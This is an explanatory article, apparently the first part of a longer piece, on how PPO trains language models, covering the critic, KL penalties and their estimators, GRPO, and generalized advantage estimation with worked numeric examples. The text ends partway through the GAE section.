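# Generalized advantage estimation and token-level critics in PPO for language models

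## How PPO trains a language model, and what the critic is for

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models after pretraining. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. During reinforcement learning, it writes complete responses to prompts, a reward model or an automatic checker scores each response, and PPO adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each response gets a single score but can contain thousands of tokens, and the update changes the probability of each token separately. PPO therefore has to turn the score into a separate training signal for each token. It does this with a second network, the critic, which predicts the final score from every partial response, and a formula, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which combines those predictions with the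 actual score.

Most of these methods were developed before they were applied to language models. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) developed GAE in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* for simulated robots learning to run and stand up. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example of PPO applied to a language model. People picked the best of four candidate texts, the researchers fitted a reward model to those choices, and PPO then trained the language model to maximize the predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that by the time ChatGPT appeared, it was common knowledge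 that OpenAI had used some variant of PPO, and many early imitators started from there.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Text generation fits the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning fairly naturally. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) uses the standard setup. The state $s_t$ is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and all the tokens so far. The action $a_t$ is the next token, which the policy (the language model in training) samples from its vocabulary. The episode ends with an end-of-sequence token. In most language model tasks, the reward comes at that token and is zero at every earlier one, apart from a possible KL penalty for drifting from the original model.

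Text is simpler than robotics in one respect, because adding a token to a prefix gives exactly one new prefix, whereas a motor command can leave a robot in many different positions. All the randomness in generating text comes from the policy's sampling.

Three quantities do most of the work from here on. The return $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from token $t$ to the end of the response. (Textbook definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor, gamma, but language model training usually sets gamma to one.) The value of a prefix is the return to expect if the current policy completes the response from there:

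$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[G_t \mid s_t\right]$$

If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the value is just the policy's chance of getting the answer right from that point. The advantage compares one particular next token with the policy's average choice. Write $Q(s_t, a_t)$ for the return to expect after choosing token $a_t$. The token's advantage is how far this exceeds the value of the prefix:

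$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Since the next prefix is certain once the token is known, $Q(s_t, a_t)$ equals the immediate reward plus $V(s_{t+1})$. So for a token in the middle of a response, with no reward of its own, the true advantage is simply the change in value that the token brings about.

Suppose a policy is partway through a word problem and is about to name an operation. The numbers here are invented.

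| Next token | Probability under the policy | Chance of a correct final answer afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "multiply" | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| "add" | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| "divide" | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The value of the prefix is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6. The three advantages, weighted by their tokens' probabilities, average to zero, as they do at any prefix. A token's advantage measures how much better it does than the policy's average at that prefix, so "add" has a negative advantage (0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1) even though the policy sometimes recovers later and reaches a correct answer half the time.

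With a single reward at the end and gamma at one, the true advantages of all the tokens in a response sum to the final score minus the value of the bare prompt. If the policy solves a prompt 60% of the time, the advantages in a correct response sum to 0.4. Most tokens in a long solution presumably have advantages close to zero.

### The policy gradient, and why the raw score is noisy

Training should raise the expected score. The difficulty is that the score comes from a checker or another network applied to sampled text, and there is no way to differentiate through the sampling. Policy gradient methods get around this with a short piece of algebra, which Lambert sets out in full. Write $p(y)$ for the probability that the policy produces response $y$, and $R(y)$ for its score. The expected score is the sum of $p(y)R(y)$ over all responses. The gradient of $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient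 of $\log p$, so the gradient of the expected score is the average, over sampled responses, of $R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)$. And because $p(y)$ is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum over tokens. The result has the general form

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

For each token in a sampled response, the update moves the model's parameters, in proportion to a weight $\Psi_t$, in the direction that makes that token more likely in its context. If $\Psi_t$ is negative, the parameters move the opposite way and the token becomes less likely.

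The algebra gives every token the same weight, $\Psi_t = R(y)$, the raw final score. This choice is correct on average, since a token that tends to lead to good outcomes appears in high-scoring responses more often than its alternatives do, but it can take many samples for the difference to show. The score of any single response combines the effects of all its tokens, so a harmless phrase in a failed solution gets the same weight as the actual mistake. Schulman and colleagues note in the GAE paper that this noise gets worse as episodes get longer.

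Subtracting a baseline can reduce the variance of the gradient estimate without adding bias, provided the baseline depends only on the prefix. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by a constant still gives zero. The natural baseline is the value of the prefix. Weighting each token's log-probability gradient by the true advantage is better still, and Schulman and colleagues describe this choice as giving almost the lowest possible variance.

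In the word problem, the choice of weight affects the variance of the update to the logit for "multiply" (the number the network outputs for that token before the outputs become probabilities). One sample contributes the weight $\Psi$ times +0.5 if the policy chose "multiply", and $\Psi$ times −0.5 if it chose something else. The average contribution is 0.15 for all three choices of weight, but the variance is 0.1275 with the raw 0-or-1 score, 0.0375 after subtracting the baseline of 0.6, and 0.0075 with the true advantage, seventeen times less than with the raw score. The exact ratio means little because this is one decision with three options, but this reduction in variance is why people use a critic.

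The critic is trained to approximate the true values, which are unknown, and how much its errors matter depends on how PPO uses it. If PPO uses it only as a baseline, a bad critic leaves the average gradient correct but fails to remove noise. If its predictions also replace part of the observed return, which reduces noise further, its errors can push the policy in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues consider this bias more dangerous than noise, because more samples average out noise, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution however much data there is. GAE's lambda parameter controls how much the estimate relies on the critic, and many of the difficulties with PPO on long responses stem from this trade-off between bias and noise.

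### The four models

In its full form PPO keeps four models in play. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, list them along with which ones the training changes:

| Model | What it does | Trained during PPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference policy | Gives the original model's token probabilities, for the KL penalty | No |
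| Reward model or checker | Scores the complete response | No |
| Critic (value model) | Predicts the value of every prefix | Yes |

The reward model and the critic are easy to confuse because both take text and output a number. The reward model scores a finished response, and developers freeze it so that the policy trains toward a fixed target. The critic predicts how well an unfinished response will turn out if the current policy completes it. As the policy improves, the critic's earlier predictions for the same prefix become too low, so the critic has to keep training alongside the policy.

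Not every run needs all four models. A rule that compares the final answer with the known one can replace the reward model, and Lambert notes that many projects training models to reason have turned off the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference policy. The critic adds substantial memory and compute, since it is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

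### One iteration of PPO

PPO repeats the following loop, usually over a batch of many prompts at once.

1. The policy samples responses. The training code stores the probability that the policy gave to each token at the time.
2. The reward model or checker scores each complete response. If there is a KL penalty, the reference policy also processes the same tokens.
3. The critic reads each response and outputs a value for every prefix. This takes one forward pass rather than thousands, since a transformer's output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point.
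4. The code combines the rewards and the values into one advantage per token, normally with GAE. It also computes the targets for training the critic.
5. The optimizer updates the policy on small portions of the batch, using the clipped objective below.
6. On the same portions, the optimizer updates the critic to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and their targets.

The loop then repeats with new responses from the updated policy. The advantages from step 4 stay fixed during the updates, so any errors the critic made in step 3 remain in them for the whole iteration.

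The clipping in step 5 exists because sampling text is slow, and it is wasteful to throw a batch away after a single gradient step. Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the gap with a ratio for each token:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{now}}}{p_t^{\text{sampling}}}$$

This is the token's probability now divided by its probability at sampling time. The objective to maximize is

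$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

with epsilon at, say, 0.2. Take a token that had probability 0.30 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards an increase up to 0.36 and goes flat after that, so the token contributes no further gradient. If its advantage is negative, the objective goes flat once the probability has fallen below 0.24. The minimum in the formula makes the clipping one-sided. Should the probability have moved the *wrong* way (a good token that has become less likely, perhaps as a side effect of other updates), the gradient stays on and pulls it back.

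The original evidence for clipping comes from simulated robotics tasks. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues ran each variant on seven of them with three random seeds, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, which was negative only because of one task with a very low score. The policies had two hidden layers of 64 units, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to language models.

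Clipping limits how far each update encourages a token's probability to move, but the sign of the advantage determines the direction. If the critic overrates a prefix so much that good continuations get negative advantages, PPO will make those continuations less likely. If a training run takes only one gradient step per batch, the ratio is always exactly one, so clipping never applies and the advantages alone determine how each token is weighted in the update.

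### GRPO, the method without a critic

The main alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 in their DeepSeekMath paper. It drops the critic and samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt instead. *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) writes out the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

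where $r_i$ is the response's score. If one response in five is correct, the group mean is 0.2 and the (population) standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct response gets +2 and the other four get −0.5 each. When all of the responses succeed, or all of them fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the policy nothing, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. The group average plays the part of the baseline, but it is a baseline for the prompt only, with no estimate for the prefixes in between, and in the basic method every token in a response shares the same advantage. Suppose a solution contains an arithmetic slip, a later correction and then the right answer. GRPO reinforces the slip exactly as strongly as the correction, whereas PPO with an accurate critic could push the two in opposite directions.

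## The rewards each token receives: the final score and the KL penalty

Before PPO can compute any advantages, it needs a reward for every token. In learning from human feedback, this reward has two parts. Each token carries a charge for being more likely under the policy than under the reference policy (the original model). The last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole response, $R(x,y)$:

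$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{at every other token} \end{cases}$$

The logarithm, or log ratio, is zero if both models give the token the same probability, about 0.69 if the policy gives it twice as much, and negative if the policy gives it less. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) controls how large the penalty is for drifting from the reference. If we add up the log ratios in a response and average over responses sampled from the policy, we get the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the KL penalty its name and is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

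*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* defines the reward for a whole response as the score minus beta times the log ratio of the response's probabilities. That log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios, so the penalty can be split by token. The split leaves the total unchanged but determines how much of the penalty each token receives.

PPO computes the log ratios once, after sampling, and doesn't differentiate through them. The penalty therefore influences the policy only through the advantages, as the score does.

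### A worked example

Suppose a response has five tokens, beta is 0.1 and the reward model's score is 1. Adding up the rewards backwards from the last token gives the return at each token. Gamma is 1, so later penalties count in full.

| Token | Log ratio | KL part | Score | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
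| 4 | −0.1 | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The third token has the largest penalty, since the policy gave it about 2.7 times the probability that the reference did. Its penalty of 0.10 lowers the returns of tokens 1, 2 and 3, but not those of tokens 4 and 5. A token's return therefore includes its own penalty and those of all later tokens. This makes sense because an early token can commit the response to a style that the reference model would rarely continue, which leads to penalties on later tokens. In a single sample, though, the third token's penalty lowers the first token's return whether or not the first token contributed to that penalty. The final score has the same credit assignment problem.

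The fourth token has the highest return, but that doesn't make it the best choice. There was simply less left to pay by then. PPO compares returns with the critic's predictions, so the critic has to predict the remaining KL cost as well as the score:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) \mid s_t\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \log\frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} \;\Big|\; s_t\right]$$

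When the reward includes a KL penalty and the final score is always 0 or 1, the value of a prefix is the chance of success minus the expected penalty on the remaining tokens. This expected penalty is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are the same model, and Yuan and colleagues rely on this when they analyze the critic's early errors. It grows as the policy drifts from the reference, so the critic has to keep learning it. In long responses, the penalty can become very large. If a response has 10,000 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.01, and beta is 0.1, the total penalty is 10, ten times the reward for a correct answer.

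The fourth token also shows that the "penalty" on a single token can be a bonus. A single token's log ratio can have either sign, although the average over all possible next tokens, which is the KL divergence at that prefix, is never negative. Suppose the policy gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives each 0.5. The log ratios are +0.182 and −0.223, and their average, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is 0.020. The sampled token therefore earns a bonus 40% of the time, and each log ratio is roughly ten times the average in magnitude.

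Computing the average exactly would remove this noise, but *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) notes that doing so over the entire vocabulary at every token takes a lot of memory. It also reports that AlpacaFarm, a software framework for experiments with human feedback, instead replaces negative values with zero. This reduces the noise but biases the estimate. In the two-option example, the average estimate rises from 0.020 to 0.109, more than five times the true divergence.

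### What the penalty is for, and how large to make it

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, give two reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of collapsing to a single kind of output, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model is a learned approximation of human preferences, so its scores mean little on text unlike anything people compared. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* adds a third reason, specific to its style tasks. People judged only whether a continuation had the desired style, such as positive sentiment, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

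The penalized objective has a known solution, which makes the role of beta more concrete. For a given prompt, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Two responses with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference, so the objective does not push the policy to settle on one of them. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 for a beta of 1 and about 22,000 for a beta of 0.1. A small beta therefore allows the policy to drift far from the reference in principle, though real runs may stop well short of that.

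Stiennon and colleagues used a beta of 0.05 for both of their main runs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, and computed the penalty in the same way. These values are hard to compare because the effect of beta depends on the spread of the reward model's scores. The 2019 researchers scaled their reward model to a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs, whereas the two later teams only shifted the scores so that human-written responses averaged zero. Even with the penalty, InstructGPT's performance dropped on several public language benchmarks, and Ouyang and colleagues reduced these drops by mixing in updates on pretraining text.

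The 2019 researchers also tried letting beta vary. They had found that runs with the same beta but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they picked a target KL divergence and adjusted beta to reach it:

$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

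One of their experiments had a target of 8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the measured divergence is 10, it is 25% above the target. The clip reduces this error to 20%, and beta rises by 2%. If the divergence is 7.2, beta falls by 1%. Since no update can raise beta by more than 2%, doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Beta therefore changes gradually, but as it changes, so do the returns that the critic has to predict. Adjusting beta seems to have been more a convenience for fair comparisons than a requirement, since Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. report a single beta for their runs.

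A fixed beta penalizes KL divergence but does not cap it, so a policy can drift very far if its reward model score rises by more than the penalty. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports this happening in a reproduction of the summarization work with openly available models. Two runs with one-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of around 50 and 85. With a beta of 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25 points per summary, yet these runs achieved a *higher* total reward than the others, penalty included. The summaries were poor even though PPO had optimized the objective successfully, so the objective was at fault. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the summaries to human-written references less than 20% of the time, and they contained long strings of words run together without spaces.

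### The end-of-text token and reward whitening

The formula assigns the score to the last token, so an implementation must read the reward model's output at the right position. The model outputs a number at every position, but in Huang and colleagues' setup only the number at the end-of-text token is meaningful, because training compared good and bad responses only at that position. The outputs at other positions are almost always negative. In one of their examples, the outputs range from about −7 to 0.2 before reaching 0.65 at the end-of-text token, so reading the score one position too early could change it drastically.

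Some responses never produce an end-of-text token. To handle them, Huang and colleagues use what they call the "EOS trick" (EOS stands for "end of sequence"), which they believe the original summarization code also contained. The policy always samples a fixed number of tokens, 53 in their case, and the code discards everything after the first end-of-text token. If there isn't one, the code replaces the reward model's score with −1. Every token then has a well-defined return, and the policy learns to finish within the limit.

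The constant of −1 works as a punishment only if finished responses usually score above it. Huang and colleagues print two summaries from their model before reinforcement learning, which their largest reward model scores at −3.4 and −4.0. On that scale, an unfinished response would have scored higher than either. The two corresponding summaries after PPO score 2.9 and 1.3, so by then failing to finish would lower the score. Huang and colleagues report that their final models always learned to end their summaries. They attribute this to their earlier decision to use separate tokens for the end of the text and for padding (filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length). When the same token is used for both, supervised training ignores it as filler, and the model may never learn to stop.

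They also turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives slightly different probabilities each time it processes a text, so the log ratios would add random penalties and bonuses unrelated to drift.

The last step, reward whitening, is optional. The code takes all the per-token rewards in a small batch, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and adds the original mean back. The aim is to keep rewards on a steady scale. Because the code adds the mean back unscaled, however, the operation does more than change the units. Applied to the five rewards in the worked example, which have a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.41, it gives

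| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −0.02 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.01 | 0.99 |
| Whitened reward | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.23 | 2.17 |

The second token, on which the policy and the reference agreed exactly, now receives a penalty of 0.25. In general, whitening divides each reward by the standard deviation $\sigma$ and then adds $\mu(1 - 1/\sigma)$, where $\mu$ is the mean. When the mean is positive and the standard deviation is below one, this added term is negative. Every token then receives the same extra penalty, so the total penalty it adds grows with the length of the response.

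This might explain what Huang and colleagues found when they trained with and without whitening. Whitening led to shorter summaries, which the judge preferred less often. The two versions did about equally well among summaries of similar length, so the lower preference rate seems to come from length rather than worse writing.

### Moving the penalty into the loss

The original form of GRPO also has a KL penalty, but adds it to the loss as a separate term. The reward contains only the score, and the optimizer differentiates through the penalty directly.

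Putting the penalty in the loss changes the credit each token gets. In the worked example, the rewards become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and all five returns are 1. The third token's drift now affects only that token, through a gradient that pulls its probability back toward the reference. If PPO also puts its penalty in the loss, the penalty no longer passes through GAE, and the critic only has to predict the score. The drawback is that the penalty no longer discourages early tokens that lead to heavy drift later. The penalty's placement also matters for clipping. A penalty in the reward is part of the advantage, so when PPO's clipping removes a token's gradient, it removes the penalty's effect along with the score's. In GRPO the penalty is outside the clipped term, so it still pulls the token's probability toward the reference.

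The choice also affects whether the update follows the intended gradient at all, and the mathematics here has caught out many implementations. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, analyze it in detail. A change in the policy's parameters affects the expected penalty in two ways: it changes the penalty on any given text, and it changes which texts the policy writes. The full gradient has a term for each:

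$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t K_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla K_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t K_t\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where $K_t$ is the estimate of the KL divergence at token $t$. A penalty in the loss supplies only the first term, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling. A penalty in the reward supplies only the second.

Whether one term is enough depends on the estimator. Shah and colleagues compare the two most common ones. Write $q_t$ for the reference's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

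$$K1_t = -\log q_t, \qquad K3_t = q_t - 1 - \log q_t$$

K1 is the log ratio used so far. K3 adds $q_t - 1$, which averages to zero over the policy's samples, so both estimators average to the KL divergence. K3 is never negative and is usually much less noisy. In the earlier two-option example (0.6 and 0.4 against 0.5 each), K1 gives 0.182 or −0.223, while K3 gives 0.016 or 0.027. Both average 0.020. K3 therefore looks like the obvious choice, and GRPO uses it.

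But an estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. In the same example, the true gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the first option's logit is 0.097, which is positive, so reducing the penalty lowers that option's probability from 0.6 toward 0.5. The table compares this gradient with the average gradient from each combination, and shows how training went when Shah and colleagues tried the combinations on real models.

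| Combination | Average gradient in the example (correct: 0.097) | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.097 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some betas |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | Partial or complete collapse at every beta |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | Stable |

K1 in the reward is correct because the first term of its full gradient averages to zero, leaving only the second. For the same reason, K1 in the loss adds noise but no regularization on average. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign in this example, so it pushes the policy slightly away from the reference.

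Using K3 in the loss gives nearly the right gradient here, but it is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which swaps the roles of the two models and averages over the reference's choices instead of the policy's. The two gradients are close only when the models are similar. If the policy gave the first option a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.6, the intended gradient would be 0.045, but K3 in the loss would give 0.49, about eleven times as much. K3 in the loss also ignores how a token affects drift later in the response.

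In their main experiments, Shah and colleagues trained two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on competition mathematics problems with betas from 0.05 to 1. At a beta of 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss, the other stable combination. The average relative gains for Qwen were 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college-level science questions, while those for Llama were 16% and 4%. The advantage was consistent, and there is a good mathematical reason to expect it, but its size varied a lot.

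Instead of a critic, these experiments used a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. They are good evidence about which gradients are right, but they don't measure the downside of having a critic predict the KL penalty over thousands of tokens. That downside is the main practical argument for removing the penalty from the reward in PPO.

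The analysis also assumes that the responses come from the current policy. This is no longer quite true once PPO takes a second gradient step on the same batch, and none of the four combinations then gives the exact gradient. Shah and colleagues credit *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) with a partial fix for penalties in the loss, which multiplies each token's estimate by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time. This corrects the gradient of the KL divergence at each token, but not the gradient of the KL divergence over the whole sequence. Correcting the whole-sequence gradient requires multiplying the ratios of all the tokens together, and this product becomes extremely noisy for long responses.

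A more radical option is to build the penalty into the value estimates. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) consider PPO's handling of the KL constraint ad hoc. They derive a method that learns values for individual next tokens under the penalized objective. On summarization and single-turn dialogue, the method optimized that objective about as well as PPO, and a language model judge preferred its outputs more often. They also show that the method is equivalent to a version of PPO in a specific sense, which suggests that the usual per-token penalty is more reasonable than its origins imply.

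### Running without a penalty

Lambert observes that many projects that train models to reason have dropped the penalty by setting beta to zero. The strongest reason is that their score comes from a rule that compares the final answer with the known one, rather than from a reward model. A reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text, so it makes sense to penalize moving away from familiar text. The rule works equally well however strange the text before the answer is. Yuan and colleagues, who developed value-calibrated PPO for long chains of thought, describe their checker as "non-hackable" for this kind of task. That is a little strong, since such a checker also rewards a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, but it doesn't have the weakness that the penalty mainly guarded against.

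A model that learns to write thousands of tokens of reasoning has to move far from where it started, and a KL penalty summed over all those tokens can outweigh a score of 0 or 1. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, lower betas, which weaken the penalty, led to higher mathematics scores in both of the stable combinations.

The same paper also reports a case where the penalty helps. Large training runs often sample text and update the policy in parallel, so the text comes from an older version of the policy. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen models this way, runs without a penalty could become unstable, and either of the two stable combinations prevented this. A beta of 0.005 was enough, a tenth of what Stiennon and colleagues had used. Shah and colleagues add that regularly resetting the reference to the current policy can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty,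 which suggests that a slowly moving reference gives much of the stability with little loss of performance.

With beta at zero, nothing directly limits how far the policy moves from the original model. PPO's clipping only limits movement relative to the policy that sampled the current batch, and many small steps can add up to any distance from the original model. The main constraints on the policy are then the learning rate, the length of training and the quality of the checker.

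Removing the KL penalty makes the critic's task much simpler, because the value of a prefix is again just the expected score. Every token in a correct response then has a return of 1 and every token in an incorrect one has a return of 0, so any difference in credit within a response has to come from the critic's predictions.

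## How GAE computes an advantage for each token

Suppose a five-token response earns a final reward of 1, and the critic predicts values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 before the five tokens, in order. There is no KL penalty, and gamma is 1. The response succeeded, but the critic's estimate fell from 0.6 to 0.3 after token 2, so it isn't obvious whether training should make token 2 more or less likely.

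### The TD residual

With exact values, a token's advantage is its own reward plus the change in value that it brings about. Replacing the exact values with the critic's predictions, written $\hat V$, gives an estimate of the advantage called the temporal-difference (TD) residual:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

No reward can follow the last token, so the value after it is zero.

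| Token | Value before | Value after | Reward | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Only the last of the five residuals contains an observed reward. The other four are differences between two of the critic's predictions. Based on the residuals, token 2 appears to be a mistake that token 3 repaired, but if the critic was wrong about the prefix before token 3, there was no mistake to repair.

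### Estimates that look further ahead

The critic's prediction right after a token may be unreliable. An alternative is to let the response run for $k$ tokens, add up the rewards along the way, and use the critic's prediction only at that point:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \gamma^k\, \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t) + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^j\, r_{t+j}$$

This is also the sum of the next $k$ residuals, each multiplied by a power of gamma:

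$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} \gamma^l \delta_{t+l}$$

The two expressions are equal because every intermediate prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. A sum that simplifies this way is called a telescoping sum.

For token 2, the one-step estimate is the residual, 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The two-step estimate is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the three-step estimate is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The four-step estimate extends to the end of the response, so it uses the observed reward instead of a prediction, which gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Whether the token looks good or bad therefore depends on how many steps the estimate covers.

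### The geometric mixture

GAE doesn't choose a single $k$. It averages all of the estimates, with weights that shrink by a factor of lambda for each extra step. Schulman and colleagues wrote the average for episodes with no fixed end. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the version for a finite response, in which $D$ is the number of tokens left, including the current one:

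$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{k=1}^{D} w_k\, \hat A_t^{(k)}, \qquad w_k = \begin{cases} (1-\lambda)\,\lambda^{k-1} & \text{if } k < D \\ \lambda^{D-1} & \text{if } k = D \end{cases}$$

The estimate that reaches the end of the response gets all the remaining weight, so the weights sum to one. For token 2 they are:

| Steps ahead | Estimate | Weight at lambda 0.95 | Weight at lambda 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
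| 1 | −0.3 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.125 |
| 4 (end of response) | 0.4 | 0.857 | 0.125 |
| Weighted average | | 0.34 | −0.05 |

We can read these weights as probabilities. Suppose we read the response from token $t$ onward. After each token, we stop with probability $1-\lambda$ and use the critic's current prediction, or read another token with probability $\lambda$. If we reach the end, we use the actual reward. GAE is the average result of this procedure. If the response never ended, we would read $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens on average, which is 20 for a lambda of 0.95 and 2 for a lambda of 0.5. With a lambda of 0.95, GAE relies mostly on the actual reward in a five-token response, but gives it a weight of only 0.006 when 100 tokens are left.

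The coin also gives a quick route to the usual formula. The residual $l$ tokens ahead enters the estimate only if we are still reading by then, which has probability $\lambda^l$. Including gamma, this gives

$$\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}} = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

where $T$ is the position of the last token. For token 2 and a lambda of 0.5, the sum is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.2 = −0.05, the same as the weighted average above.

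### The backward recursion

Computing this sum separately for every token would repeat a lot of work. The sum for token $t$ is its own residual plus $\gamma\lambda$ times the sum for the next token, so training code starts at the end and works backwards:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \hat A_{T+1} = 0$$

With lambda at 0.95, token 5 gets its residual of 0.2. Token 4 gets 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.29, token 3 gets 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.29 = 0.68, and so on. The results for four settings of lambda are:

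| Token | Lambda 0 | Lambda 0.5 | Lambda 0.95 | Lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.3 | −0.05 | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

For the same response and predictions, PPO would discourage token 2 at a lambda of 0.5 and reinforce it at 0.95. The sign of its advantage changes at a lambda of about 0.57. Token 5 has an advantage of 0.2 in every column because no residuals follow it.

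To see where token 2's credit comes from, it helps to follow the residuals instead of the tokens. *GRPO-λ* (2025), which adapts GAE to training without a critic, rearranges the policy gradient this way:

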